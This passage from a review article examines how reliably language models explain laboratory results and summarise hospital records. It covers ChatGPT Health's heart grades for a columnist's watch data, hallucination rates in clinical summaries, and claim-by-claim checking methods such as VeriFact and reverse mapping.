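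Results were more mixed in studies of more specialised reports. Liu and colleagues tested five models on 120 real urine reports from patients with kidney disease. Several did well overall but had difficulty with analyser-specific information and sometimes hallucinated. Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 on 200 tumour marker reports and found meaningful differences in interpretation and hallucination rates.

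Bhasuran and colleagues tested how well models reason about laboratory results, using 99 scenarios they wrote about creatinine, vitamin D and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The models did worse as the reasoning became more demanding, especially on counterfactual questions, such as what a result would have been if the patient had not had some condition. Patients are likely to ask such questions ("would this be normal if I lost weight?"), and a single laboratory report doesn't contain enough information to answer them.

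The models named in these studies are all more than a year old, so today's models may well do better. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad note that companies can change a commercial model after a laboratory has tested it. They recommend recording the exact version and testing again after a substantial update.

Explanations that compare a result with earlier ones can also work. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* (2026) describes a language model that rewrote 60 heart ultrasound reports for patients and included comparisons with previous scans. Clinicians gave the texts an average score of 18.15 out of 20. They found one hallucination, in which the model inferred from an isolated abnormality in the heart's electrical conduction that the patient needed a pacemaker. That is a low rate, but the error could have seriously alarmed the patient.

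### ChatGPT Health and ten years of watch data

On January 7, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a part of ChatGPT that people could connect to their health data and apps. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, joined the waiting list and then gave ChatGPT Health a decade of his Apple Watch data. He describes this in *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also published.

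The data contained 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, or more than 1,600 heartbeat measurements a day. These are too many to explain one by one, so software first has to reduce them to something like averages and trends. OpenAI told Fowler that it had written custom code to organise the data and put them in context.

Fowler asked for health recommendations and any warning signs. ChatGPT praised his sleep and activity but advised him to talk to his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F. When he questioned the grade, ChatGPT called it a blunt reading of data from the device alone and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. After he connected them, the grade rose to a D.

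Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F. He considered Fowler's risk of a heart attack so low that Fowler's insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. The cardiologist Eric Topol, of the Scripps Research Institute, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless" and said the product was not ready to give medical advice.

The main objection to the grade was that ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol but based much of its negative assessment on VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Measuring VO2 max properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and an Apple Watch only estimates it. Apple says it has validated its fitness measures, but independent researchers have found that the estimates can be too low, by 13% on average. At that average error, a person with a true value of 40 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute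 would get an estimate of 34.8. ChatGPT could not have corrected Fowler's figure by adding the 13% back, because an average error doesn't show how far off any one person's estimate is. But it could have said that the figure was an estimate and given it less weight.

Topol had a similar complaint about heart-rate variability, another watch reading that ChatGPT emphasised. He considered it too imprecise to be the main basis for an assessment.

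Fowler also asked for a chart of his resting heart rate, and the readings swung sharply whenever he got a new watch. Suppose someone's true rate stays at 60 beats per minute, but the old watch shows 58 and the new one 63. The statement "Your resting heart rate has risen by five beats" would match the readings but be false. A change of watch is an obvious possible explanation for the "notable increase" that ChatGPT had warned Fowler about, but his column doesn't establish whether it was the cause.

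The grade also changed as he repeated the question, first rising to a C and then varying between F and B. In some conversations, ChatGPT lost track of his sex, his age or recent vital signs, and it sometimes left out blood tests that it could access. Topol called this randomness "totally unacceptable", because it could frighten healthy people and reassure unhealthy ones.

Anthropic launched a similar service, Claude for Healthcare, a few days after OpenAI's. Claude gave Fowler's heart a C, with a D+ for the VO2 max estimate. When he repeated the question, its grades stayed between C and B−. Neither product suggested testing for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that Fowler's doctor decided to check. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* asks whether that test was necessary, given how low the doctor thought the risk was.

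OpenAI and Anthropic replied that their products were in early testing and were not meant for clinical assessment. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the large swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbots' answers naturally vary, and that Claude can give only general context for health data. Apple said it had not worked directly with either company on these products.

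This test involved only one man, and the question had no correct answer. No medical standard defines an F for heart health, and nothing in the watch data separates a D from a C. Fowler's doctor was also answering a narrower question, since a person can be unfit and still have a low risk of a heart attack. These objections don't explain why the grades ranged from F to B on the same data, but they do suggest that ChatGPT should have declined to give a grade, as it declined to estimate when Fowler would die. He was happier with narrower requests that ChatGPT could answer from the data, such as plotting it or showing how his activity had changed after he had children.

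Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, gave a much more favourable account in the same week. Her 27-year-old daughter has a rare autoimmune disease, and a trial of a new treatment had rejected her because she also had ulcerative colitis. According to MedCity News, the daughter uploaded her large medical record and asked ChatGPT Health to find another trial. It found the same one. According to its response, she was eligible because her record pointed to a different, milder form of colitis that the trial did not exclude. It also found an old tonsil biopsy report with a recommendation to check for autoimmune disease, which Gleason said no one had ever noticed.

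The two accounts are compatible because the tasks were so different. Anyone can check the biopsy report for the recommendation, but the revised diagnosis is an inference from the record that a doctor needs to confirm. Gleason doesn't say in her account whether the trial accepted her daughter. She wants patients to use such tools together with a doctor. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine on the same panel, also found them useful but expected the best tools for patients to be more tailored to the individual than a generic ChatGPT.

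OpenAI has since changed both the product and the models. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, did substantially better on health evaluations than GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March. The evaluations score realistic conversations against criteria written by doctors. They don't show whether ChatGPT would now give the same assessment if asked twice about the same ten years of watch data.

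OpenAI released the service more widely on July 23, 2026, opening it to users in the United States (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). A day later, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)* described a serious error the service made about its reporter. The service reached Android phones in November (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, 2026).

### How often summaries of hospital records are wrong

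Doctors face the same problems when a language model summarises a patient's record for them. Such summaries are already routine. According to Galen Growth, Epic reports that people used its Art Insights tool more than 16 million times a month as of February 2026.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, summarised 100 randomly chosen emergency visits in San Francisco. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5's were free of errors. Inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan for the patient's care, while omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. Most errors were minor. Their potential for harm averaged 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm")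 or more.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences produced under 18 experimental set-ups and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of those hallucinations were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management.

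Kahl and colleagues collected comments from ten doctors in San Diego, who tried Epic's summarisation tool on real records in August and September 2024. The tool used the original GPT-4 of March 2023. One summary described a narrowed heart valve as moderate, although the cardiologist's note called it "severe". Another left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, which was mentioned in one of the source notes.

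Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a much larger evaluation in August 2026, covering 706 summaries by Epic's IP Insights tool in a system of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports their figures. The team checked most of the summaries with a program that split each one into small claims and looked for hallucinations, a method that makes errors of its own.

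| Study | What it counted | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues, GPT-4 | Summaries with at least one error of each kind | Inaccuracy 10%, hallucination 42%, omission 47% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Errors by sentence | Hallucination 1.47%, omission 3.45% |
| Kahl and colleagues, GPT-4 | Doctors' comments on 147 summaries | Hallucination or other error 5, missing information 46 |
| Bodanki and colleagues, via Yesil Science | 40,452 claims in 671 summaries | Flagged as hallucination 11.79% |

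Much of the difference between these figures comes from what each study counted. Kahl and colleagues mention that Asgari's sentences came from 450 notes, or about 29 per note. At 1.47% per sentence, a note would contain 0.42 hallucinations on average. If the hallucinations were spread at random, about a third of the notes would have at least one, which isn't far from the 42% Kornblith and colleagues found.

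That calculation doesn't explain the 11.79%. The summaries in the August 2026 study had about 60 claims each, so the program flagged about seven per summary. The program's own errors may be part of the explanation. The researchers compared its judgments with doctors' on only five summaries, and they differed on about 9 of 295 claims. If all the disagreements were false alarms and the same held elsewhere, the true rate would be nearer 9%. If they were all missed errors, it would be nearer 15%. Yesil Science's statement that nearly one in eight clinical facts "was fabricated" overstates the finding, because the figure includes the program's mistakes and doesn't distinguish an invented diagnosis from a slightly wrong detail.

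The tool used on average only 5.8% of a patient's available notes, but hospital notes repeat one another heavily, so this doesn't mean that 94% of the information was missing. A more worrying result is that when the tool generated each summary twice, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning. Both versions could be grounded and mention different facts, but a doctor who sees only one can't know what the other would have included.

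The five errors in the San Diego study are probably an undercount, since the doctors could comment only on what they noticed. Kahl and colleagues point out that omissions are even easier to miss because nothing in the summary draws attention to them. The simple ratings also hid some problems. The doctors marked 133 of 208 summaries as positive, but in some cases the doctor who gave the positive rating also described a fault in a written comment.

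### Compared with summaries by doctors

Doctors also leave things out and make mistakes, so a language model's error rate should be compared with theirs. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) had reviewers in a Dutch hospital compare 292 pairs of summaries written at the end of a hospital stay, one by a doctor and one by a model. The doctors' summaries were slightly more complete and the model's slightly more concise, with no significant difference in correctness. Even so, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries, compared with 85.3% of the model's.

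*Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department* compared one-line patient summaries written by doctors and by a large language model, without telling the raters who had written them. The model's summaries averaged 4.18 for accuracy and the doctors' 3.40, and the model's also scored higher for completeness and usefulness. The raters preferred the model's summary in 50.5% of cases and the doctor's in 38.4%. The doctors' summaries conveyed more context but sometimes omitted key details.

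A New York study found the opposite on accuracy. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested Epic's tool on 100 general medical admissions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the human ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts. Light editing can therefore mean either that the draft was good or that the editor missed errors.

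The same ambiguity affects a Stanford pilot in which 11 hospital doctors received drafts for ten weeks. According to TechTarget, a system using Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the drafts each night, and the doctors could choose whether to use them. Stanford (2026) reports that the summaries were safe with rare errors and that the doctors felt less burnt out, although they saved only a modest amount of time. The safety results rely on the doctors' own reports, so they would not include errors the doctors did not notice.

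Spangler (2026), in *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better*, reports that researchers at Stony Brook University found that AI wrote simpler and more concise care plans for patients leaving hospital than doctors did. A patient is more likely to understand such a plan, but a shorter text has less room for details such as the kidney patient's earlier creatinine of 1.1. Without that earlier result, the 2.1 could be new or years old.

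## Checking a text against a table, claim by claim

Doctors who check a language model's text by reading it miss errors, especially omissions. When the source data are a short table, a program can do much of the checking. It splits the text into claims, such as "creatinine is 1.2" or "blood pressure raised the risk", and looks up each one in the table. A second language model usually does the splitting, which is called *claim extraction*.

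Comparing whole texts is a poor substitute for checking each claim, because two texts about goals and fouls resemble each other even if they disagree about whether goals help. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues converted each narrative into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content, and measured how similar it was to a narrative a person wrote about the same case. When they reversed the order and the signs in the SHAP tables, nearly all the ranks and most of the signs in the resulting narratives were wrong, but the similarity fell by little more than 1% at most.

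### From the table to a score

The first step is to record the correct answers before anyone reads the text. For the invented kidney patient, these are the values, signs and ranks of the three features with the largest contributions: creatinine, age and systolic blood pressure. Van den Bulck and colleagues took their correct answers directly from the prompt given to the writing model. They counted a value as correct only if it matched exactly, and a predicted probability only if it matched within 0.01. Exact matching suits an age, but it would reject "a creatinine of about 2", so a hospital might set a margin for each feature.

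Next, the extractor reads the text, along with descriptions of the features and the codes for any categories, but not this patient's values or contributions. If its prompt contained the 2.1, it might return that number instead of the 1.2 in the text, and the error would go unnoticed. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, the extractor filled in a form with the predicted probability, the text's three most important features in order, and a value and direction for each. The form also covered every other feature the text might mention. The instructions warned against mistaking a group average for the person's own value. The extractor could leave a value blank but had to choose plus or minus for the direction, so it would have had to guess the direction from a phrase like "blood pressure also played a part".

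A simple rule then compares the form with the right answers, without a language model. It looks features up by name, so creatinine earns credit for a correct direction even if the text puts it in the wrong place. The faulty text about the kidney patient was:

> At 71, age is the main reason for the raised risk. A creatinine of 1.2 adds to it, as does his blood pressure.

| Feature | In the table | In the text | Value | Direction | Rank |
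|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 2.1, raises risk, first | 1.2, raises risk, second | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Age | 71, raises risk, second | 71, raises risk, first | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118, lowers risk, third | No value, raises risk, third | Not stated | Wrong | Right |

Blood pressure is ranked third only because the text mentions it last. Two of the three directions are right, so the *sign accuracy* is 2/3. Only one feature has the right rank, so the *rank accuracy* is 1/3.

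Scoring ranks by position can be harsh. If the text had put blood pressure first, followed by creatinine and age, all three positions would be wrong, although creatinine would still correctly come before age. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest Kendall's τ, which compares the features in pairs, as an alternative. The faulty text has two of the three pairs in the right order, and the version with blood pressure first has one.

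Ranks are even harder to get right in longer lists. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, a study in which language models wrote, checked and corrected narratives, used texts with four features and texts with eight. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the extractor, the first drafts scored 90.5% for rank with four features and 75.0% with eight. The drop could come from errors in the writing, the extraction or both, since both tasks are harder with more features.

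### Values that the text never gives

The text about the kidney patient gives no number for blood pressure, and researchers disagree on how to score that. Suppose a text should cover *n* features, states *c* values correctly and leaves *u* unstated. The two treatments are:

$$\text{unstated values left out}=\frac{c}{n-u},\qquad \text{unstated values counted as correct}=\frac{c+u}{n}$$

Ichmoukhamedov et al. and Van den Bulck et al. use the first formula, and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* uses the second. Here *n* is 3, *c* is 1 and *u* is 1, so the *value accuracy* is 1/(3 − 1) = 1/2 under the first formula and (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3 under the second. The second formula never gives a lower result than the first, so value accuracies from the two groups of studies aren't directly comparable.

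Neither formula penalises a missing number, because the researchers didn't want narratives crammed with figures. But this means that leaving numbers out can raise the score. If the writer deleted "of 1.2" from the faulty text, its value accuracy would rise to 100% under either formula. Anyone who reports value accuracy should therefore also report how many values the texts contained. A hospital that requires the number can count a missing one as an error, which gives this text a value accuracy of 1/3.

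Averages also don't show how many texts contain an error. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* started from 100 narratives about diabetes, stroke, school results, football and credit. They averaged 90.0% for rank, 95.8% for sign and 99.0% for value, but the extractor flagged 31 of them as containing at least one error, including 13 of the 40 about diabetes and stroke.

### How often the extractor misreads

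Van den Bulck and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen extractions with the narratives by hand and found 94 fully correct. Of the other six, three had a wrong value, one had a wrong sign, one had the wrong main features, and one omitted a probability given in the narrative. They used xAI's Grok 4.20 as the extractor because language models tend to favour text from their own family, and no xAI model had written any of the narratives.

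The extractor got one sign wrong in about 300, or 0.3%. That rate is low, but it matters when the texts themselves have few wrong signs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 1.4% of signs wrong by this measure, and extractor errors could account for roughly a quarter of that, though a single error is too few to estimate the rate well. Van den Bulck and colleagues also rechecked the extractions behind every significant difference they reported.

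An extractor can raise a false alarm about a correct text or miss an error in a faulty one. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested GPT-4o for both problems in 2024. They shuffled the SHAP values among the features, had GPT-4o write 60 narratives from the shuffled tables, and found that the check flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives written by people. Seven of those eight contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, so the check raised one false alarm among 53 correct narratives.

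The perfect result on shuffled tables doesn't show that GPT-4o would notice a single wrong sign in an otherwise correct paragraph, because shuffling usually produces several errors in a text, and catching any one of them was enough to flag it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* later found more false alarms, but it examined only the flagged texts, partly because the 60 shuffled cases had produced no misses, so it did not check for misses. The 100 random extractions are better evidence, since they included texts that had passed. In a hospital, a miss is worse than a false alarm because nobody looks again at a text that has passed.

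Many false alarms come from wording that a human reader would also find unclear. One football narrative listed its features in the right order, but described ball possession as "slightly" improving the team's chances and attempts on goal as giving a "minor" boost. A reader can't tell from those words which counted more. When a revised version called them the "second most impactful" and "third most important" factors, the extractor got the ranks right. Asking for explicit ranks in the prompt would therefore help both the checker and the reader.

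As texts improve, a growing share of the flags will be false. In one experiment, five language models each had up to ten rounds to correct the same 100 narratives. At the end, their own checks still flagged 27 of the 500 results. In 23 of those, the extractor had misread a narrative that was correct or arguably correct.

The score also depends on which model is used as the extractor. Five models each read the same 100 starting narratives five times, at the setting that makes their output most repeatable. Rank accuracy was 90.5% every time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but ranged from 84.7% to 87.5% with Llama 3.3 70B and from 90.5% to 92.2% with DeepSeek V3.2. A difference of a few points between two writing models therefore means little if different extractors scored them. Values were much easier, with accuracy between 98.8% and 99.5% in every reading.

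As one remedy, the researchers had all five models fill in the form and kept the most common answer for each value, sign and rank. If five readers each made an error 10% of the time, independently, a majority would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. The real gains were smaller. Across 25 combinations of language model and system design, the measured accuracy of the final texts rose in 19, stayed the same in one and fell in five. Three of the five falls involved DeepSeek V3.2, which seems to have been the best reader and to have had its correct answers outvoted by the other models. The votes also guided the corrections, so part of the improvement may have come from better rewriting.

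Voting fails when several models misread the same wording. In the systems built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, voting still produced 18 false alarms. In ten of these cases, two of the five models had read the text correctly. In four cases only one had, and in the remaining four none had. Sending every split vote to a person would have caught 14 of the 18, but the person would also have had to check the split votes that came out right.

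### Turning the text back into a row

If a text is supposed to contain a patient's whole row of data, a checker can try to rebuild the row from the text alone. This method, called *reverse mapping*, tests whether the text preserves the values. It does not involve contributions, signs or ranks.

*LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (Maliha and Kabir, 2026) checks generated reports against 1,190 records with 11 columns each, including age, chest pain type, blood pressure and cholesterol. A language model wrote a short clinical report from each record, compared the report with the record, and corrected any missing or contradictory values. It then extracted the values from the corrected report and converted them back into the original codes. Categories had to match the record exactly, and numbers had to be within 0.5. The *consistency score* is the percentage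 of columns that match.

The average score was 94.61%, but only 539 records (45.3%) had no mismatches. Another 596 scored at least 90% without being perfect, so each had one mismatch, since one mismatch in 11 columns gives 90.9% and two give 81.8%. The remaining 55 records must have had exactly two each for the average to be 94.61%. More than half of the records therefore lost or changed at least one value.

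The mismatches are also unevenly spread, and 50% of the records had exactly one. If each column had failed at random 5.4% of the time, about 34% would have had one mismatch and 54% would have had none. A single column that failed repeatedly could explain the difference, perhaps one that uses category codes, but Maliha and Kabir don't give the results by column.

The margin of 0.5 is strict for some columns and loose for others. For a cholesterol of 214 mg/dL, it allows only rounding. The column for ST depression, a change in the heart tracing during exercise, often has values of only one or two millimetres, so the margin would accept a reported 1.1 when the true value is 1.5. For the kidney patient, it would accept a creatinine of 1.7 in place of 2.1.

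Maliha and Kabir don't specify which model did which step, but they describe the process as if one language model wrote, corrected and read every report. If so, a high score mainly shows that the model can decode its own writing. Suppose it misinterprets code 4 for chest pain as "typical angina", the classic chest pain of heart disease. It writes that phrase, leaves it uncorrected, and later converts it back to a 4. The column matches the original table even though a doctor reading the report would see a false statement.

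Something similar may have happened in the published example, which describes a 48-year-old woman with chest pain of "type 4, indicative of typical angina". In the code book for the original heart data, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), code 1 means typical angina and code 4 means "asymptomatic". A copy of the data on Hugging Face lists the chest pain of a woman with the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol as asymptomatic. Because the report also contains the number 4, even an extractor from another company could copy that number and record a match.

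A program could prevent this error by looking up each code in the code book before the language model receives the record. The report should then contain only the words, so that the extractor has to interpret them. A different model should do the extraction, and a person should compare a sample of reports with the code book. Scoring the first drafts would also help, since the 94.61% applies to reports that the model had already corrected. Some of the remaining 5.39% may not be errors in the reports, because the extractor can assign the wrong code to a correct sentence.

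### What a perfect score can hide

A text can report every value, sign and rank correctly and still contain ungrounded claims. The unsupported "his" in the kidney text has no effect on any score. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave a feature out of the calculation if it isn't an input to the prediction model, so adding "his diabetes also raised the risk" would not lower the text's score, even if the patient had no diabetes. Counting the claims that match no row would reveal such additions.

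Causal additions such as "The statin is protecting his kidneys" are harder to judge. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had their extractor summarise each such reason in one sentence, and tried to test the sentences with *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each successive word or piece of a word. If each has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". The researchers also rewrote 47 reasons by hand to make them less sensible, and perplexity rose for 42.

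Perplexity measures how ordinary a sentence sounds, so it failed to detect plausible falsehoods. When language models had to explain SHAP tables with reversed signs, the perplexity of their reasons rose inconsistently for two models and fell for the other two, presumably because the models had produced natural-sounding arguments for the false directions. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* repeated the test, found negligible differences and dropped it.

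Judging the claim about the statin would require evidence from outside the table, preferably a trial that measured the drug's effect on kidney injury. A claim such as "older kidneys have less reserve" should be checked against a textbook or guideline. If a hospital has no such source, the program can at least mark every stated reason as unsupported by the table.

Checking each claim doesn't catch omissions, so Van den Bulck and colleagues also measured *completeness*, the share of the top three features that a text mentions. The sentence "A creatinine of 2.1 and an age of 71 both raise the risk" is true but misleading, and would score 2/3 because it leaves out one of the three. The five language models they tested averaged between 94.3% and 99.9%.

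A completeness check for three features still ignores the statin and the average risk. A stricter check could add up the contributions of the features that the text mentions. For creatinine and age alone, this gives a risk of 45%, but the prediction is 33%. A program could flag the 12-point gap, but it would need the full list of contributions, and someone would have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

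A claim-by-claim check can miss errors stated in vague words. The extractor in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* had instructions to return no value for words such as "many" or "often". If it treated "low" the same way, "a low creatinine" would count as an unstated value. For a patient with a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL, that phrase is as wrong as "a creatinine of 1.2", but it would score higher.

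The checker would need a range for each word like "low" or "normal", in the right units and for the right kind of patient. It would also need a reference point for "low". The kidney patient's systolic pressure of 118 is low compared with the average of 130 in the data, but normal by clinical standards. The heart report calls the woman's fasting blood sugar normal, but the column records only whether the level was above 120 mg/dL. Doctors usually count a level below 100 as normal, yet 115 would have the same code as 85. Reverse mapping would recover the correct code but would not detect that the claim is unsupported.

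Comparing a text with a table can't reveal errors in the table itself. *Heart Disease Dataset (Comprehensive)* (Siddhartha, 2020) has the same number of records and columns as the dataset that Maliha and Kabir used, and probably contains the same data. Its users report that 172 records list cholesterol as 0, apparently because someone replaced missing values with zeros. A report that gave such a patient's cholesterol as 0 mg/dL would match the table. Users also found 272 duplicate records, so the average of 94.61% may cover only 918 different patients.

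Simple limits on the values would catch the zeros, since no living person has a cholesterol of 0, and a search for identical rows would find the duplicates. A wrong but believable number can pass both checks. If the laboratory had measured the kidney patient's creatinine as 1.2 and someone had typed 2.1 into the table, a text that gave the true value would lose points. Only the original laboratory report could show which number was right.

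## Checking a text against a whole patient record

A program can check a claim about creatinine against a table by looking in the creatinine row, but most claims about a patient have no corresponding row. Suppose a language model writes that the kidney patient "has an acute kidney injury, with creatinine up from 1.1 last month and no history of kidney disease". The laboratory system contains the current value of 2.1, but the 1.1 may appear only in a letter about the check-up. An old note may list chronic kidney disease because one doctor suspected it and others copied the entry, while a specialist ruled it out in a letter. If the record starts only last year, it can't establish that the patient has no history of kidney disease, even if no note mentions any.

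A patient record often lacks evidence for statements that are correct. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split doctors' discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 facts. A language model then searched each patient's earlier notes and found support for only 18.8% of the facts. The doctors presumably hadn't made up the rest, since they had talked to the patients and planned their follow-up, and the dataset lacks most notes from outside intensive care. When two language models wrote summaries from the earlier notes alone, about 64% of their facts were supported. The rest may include inventions, but also reasonable inferences and facts whose support the checker missed.

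### How VeriFact works

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a text about a patient against the notes in that patient's record. Every step uses openly available models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B.

VeriFact first splits the text into claims. It can use whole sentences or have Llama rewrite them as *atomic claims*, each of which states one thing. Atomic claims are easier to judge because a whole sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. But the rewriting can create nonsense. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said that they showed no sign of various diseases, including an infection around the eye. Llama turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, though that scan can't examine the eye area.

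The system splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores the resulting facts in a database. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 facts that resemble the claim in meaning or wording, along with the type, author and time of each fact's source note. Llama then labels the claim *supported*, *not supported* (the facts contradict it or support only part of it) or *not addressed* (the facts don't mention it).

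In the published example, Llama had summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact labelled 27 of 30 claims as supported. One of the other three was that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock. The notes showed that they had intubated him for a procedure, so the cause in the summary was made up. VeriFact also labelled his history of heart muscle disease "not supported" because the retrieved facts didn't mention it. Under the system's own definitions, the label should have been "not addressed". The judge saw only the retrieved facts, so another note may have mentioned the disease.

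### How far VeriFact and clinicians agree

Chung and colleagues tested the system on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries of the same stay, one by a doctor and one by Llama. The summaries yielded 13,290 statements, and three clinicians labelled each one using the patient's notes. The majority decided the final label, with further review when all three disagreed. The first round of labelling took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label.

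| Text checked | Clinicians' agreement with one another | VeriFact's agreement with the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's summaries, atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Llama's summaries, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Doctors' summaries, atomic claims | 73.3% | 79.2% (supported or not) |
| Doctors' summaries, sentences | 66.6% | 78.5% (supported or not) |

For the doctors' summaries, the VeriFact figures combine the two negative labels, which makes agreement easier.

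Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact seems to check facts better than the average clinician. The table doesn't show that, because it reports how often clinicians agreed with one another, but how often VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' majority. If three clinicians split two to one on 17% of claims and agreed on the rest, any two of them would agree about 88.5% of the time, but each would match the majority about 94% of the time, well above VeriFact's 88.8%. The same calculation for sentences gives about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact. This method slightly favors the clinicians, since each one's vote helps form the majority.

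The clinicians' labels are also least reliable for unsupported claims, which matter most. When at least one clinician chose "not supported", agreement was 31% to 34%. If three people split two against one, one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%, so the three clinicians can rarely have been unanimous that a claim was unsupported. VeriFact had trouble with the negative labels too. In the configuration the researchers examined in detail, it never labelled a sentence from Llama's summaries "not addressed".

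Agreement would probably fall if a doctor edited a draft before the check, because the doctor may add information that isn't yet in the notes. VeriFact also treats the record as true, so it would accept the copied entry about chronic kidney disease if it retrieved that note but not the specialist's letter.

### What researchers have added

VeriFact's agreement with clinicians improved as it retrieved more facts, and agreement was still improving at 50 facts, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. Searching the whole record worked better than searching only the current stay. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), the version of the dataset released in August, contains 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from other judges, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models.

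Other groups now use this dataset to train checkers. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) describes "not supported" as an explicit contradiction, although the original label also covers partial support. The same label can therefore have different meanings in two checkers.

Negative claims, such as "no history of kidney disease", need a separate search because finding nothing similar in the notes proves little. *VERGE* (2026), a system that looks for symptoms of bowel cancer in clinical notes, searches for text suggesting that a finding is present before accepting a claim that it is absent. The search includes other names for the finding, so a note about "renal impairment" could count against a claim of no kidney disease.

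VeriFact searches only notes, but many claims concern laboratory values and drugs that hospitals store in tables. *Dossier Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy* describes an earlier system that turns a claim into a database query. For "creatinine is up from 1.1", the query would return the dated results, and a doctor could check them without understanding the query. The language model that writes the query never receives the patient's data. A hospital would need both methods, since a query can't find a value that exists only in a letter.

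### Why a real quotation may not prove a claim

A checker can require the writing model to quote its evidence, instead of searching for evidence afterwards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable by Construction*, using four American guidelines about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They gave 14 models 222 invented questions with relevant sections of the guidelines, and asked for an exact quotation after every claim. A program checked that each quotation was in the source. A language model then judged whether the quotations alone proved the whole claim.

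| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims fully proved by it | Claims fully proved after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Counting only claims that had a real quotation, the share fully proved ranged from 33.8% for Kimi K3 to 79.0% for GPT-5 mini.

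In most failures, the model added a detail that was missing from the passage it quoted. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The passage it quoted mentioned the aspirin, the dose and the reason, but not the 12 weeks. Less often, a model strengthened a recommendation, extended it to more patients than the guideline did, or presented an association as a cause.

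When Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the guideline sections again, it found the missing evidence for most of these claims, so the low percentages don't mean that most of them were false. Claude Opus 5 had mostly quoted too little. Longer sentences were harder to prove, but the Claude models did worse than GPT-5.4 at every length.

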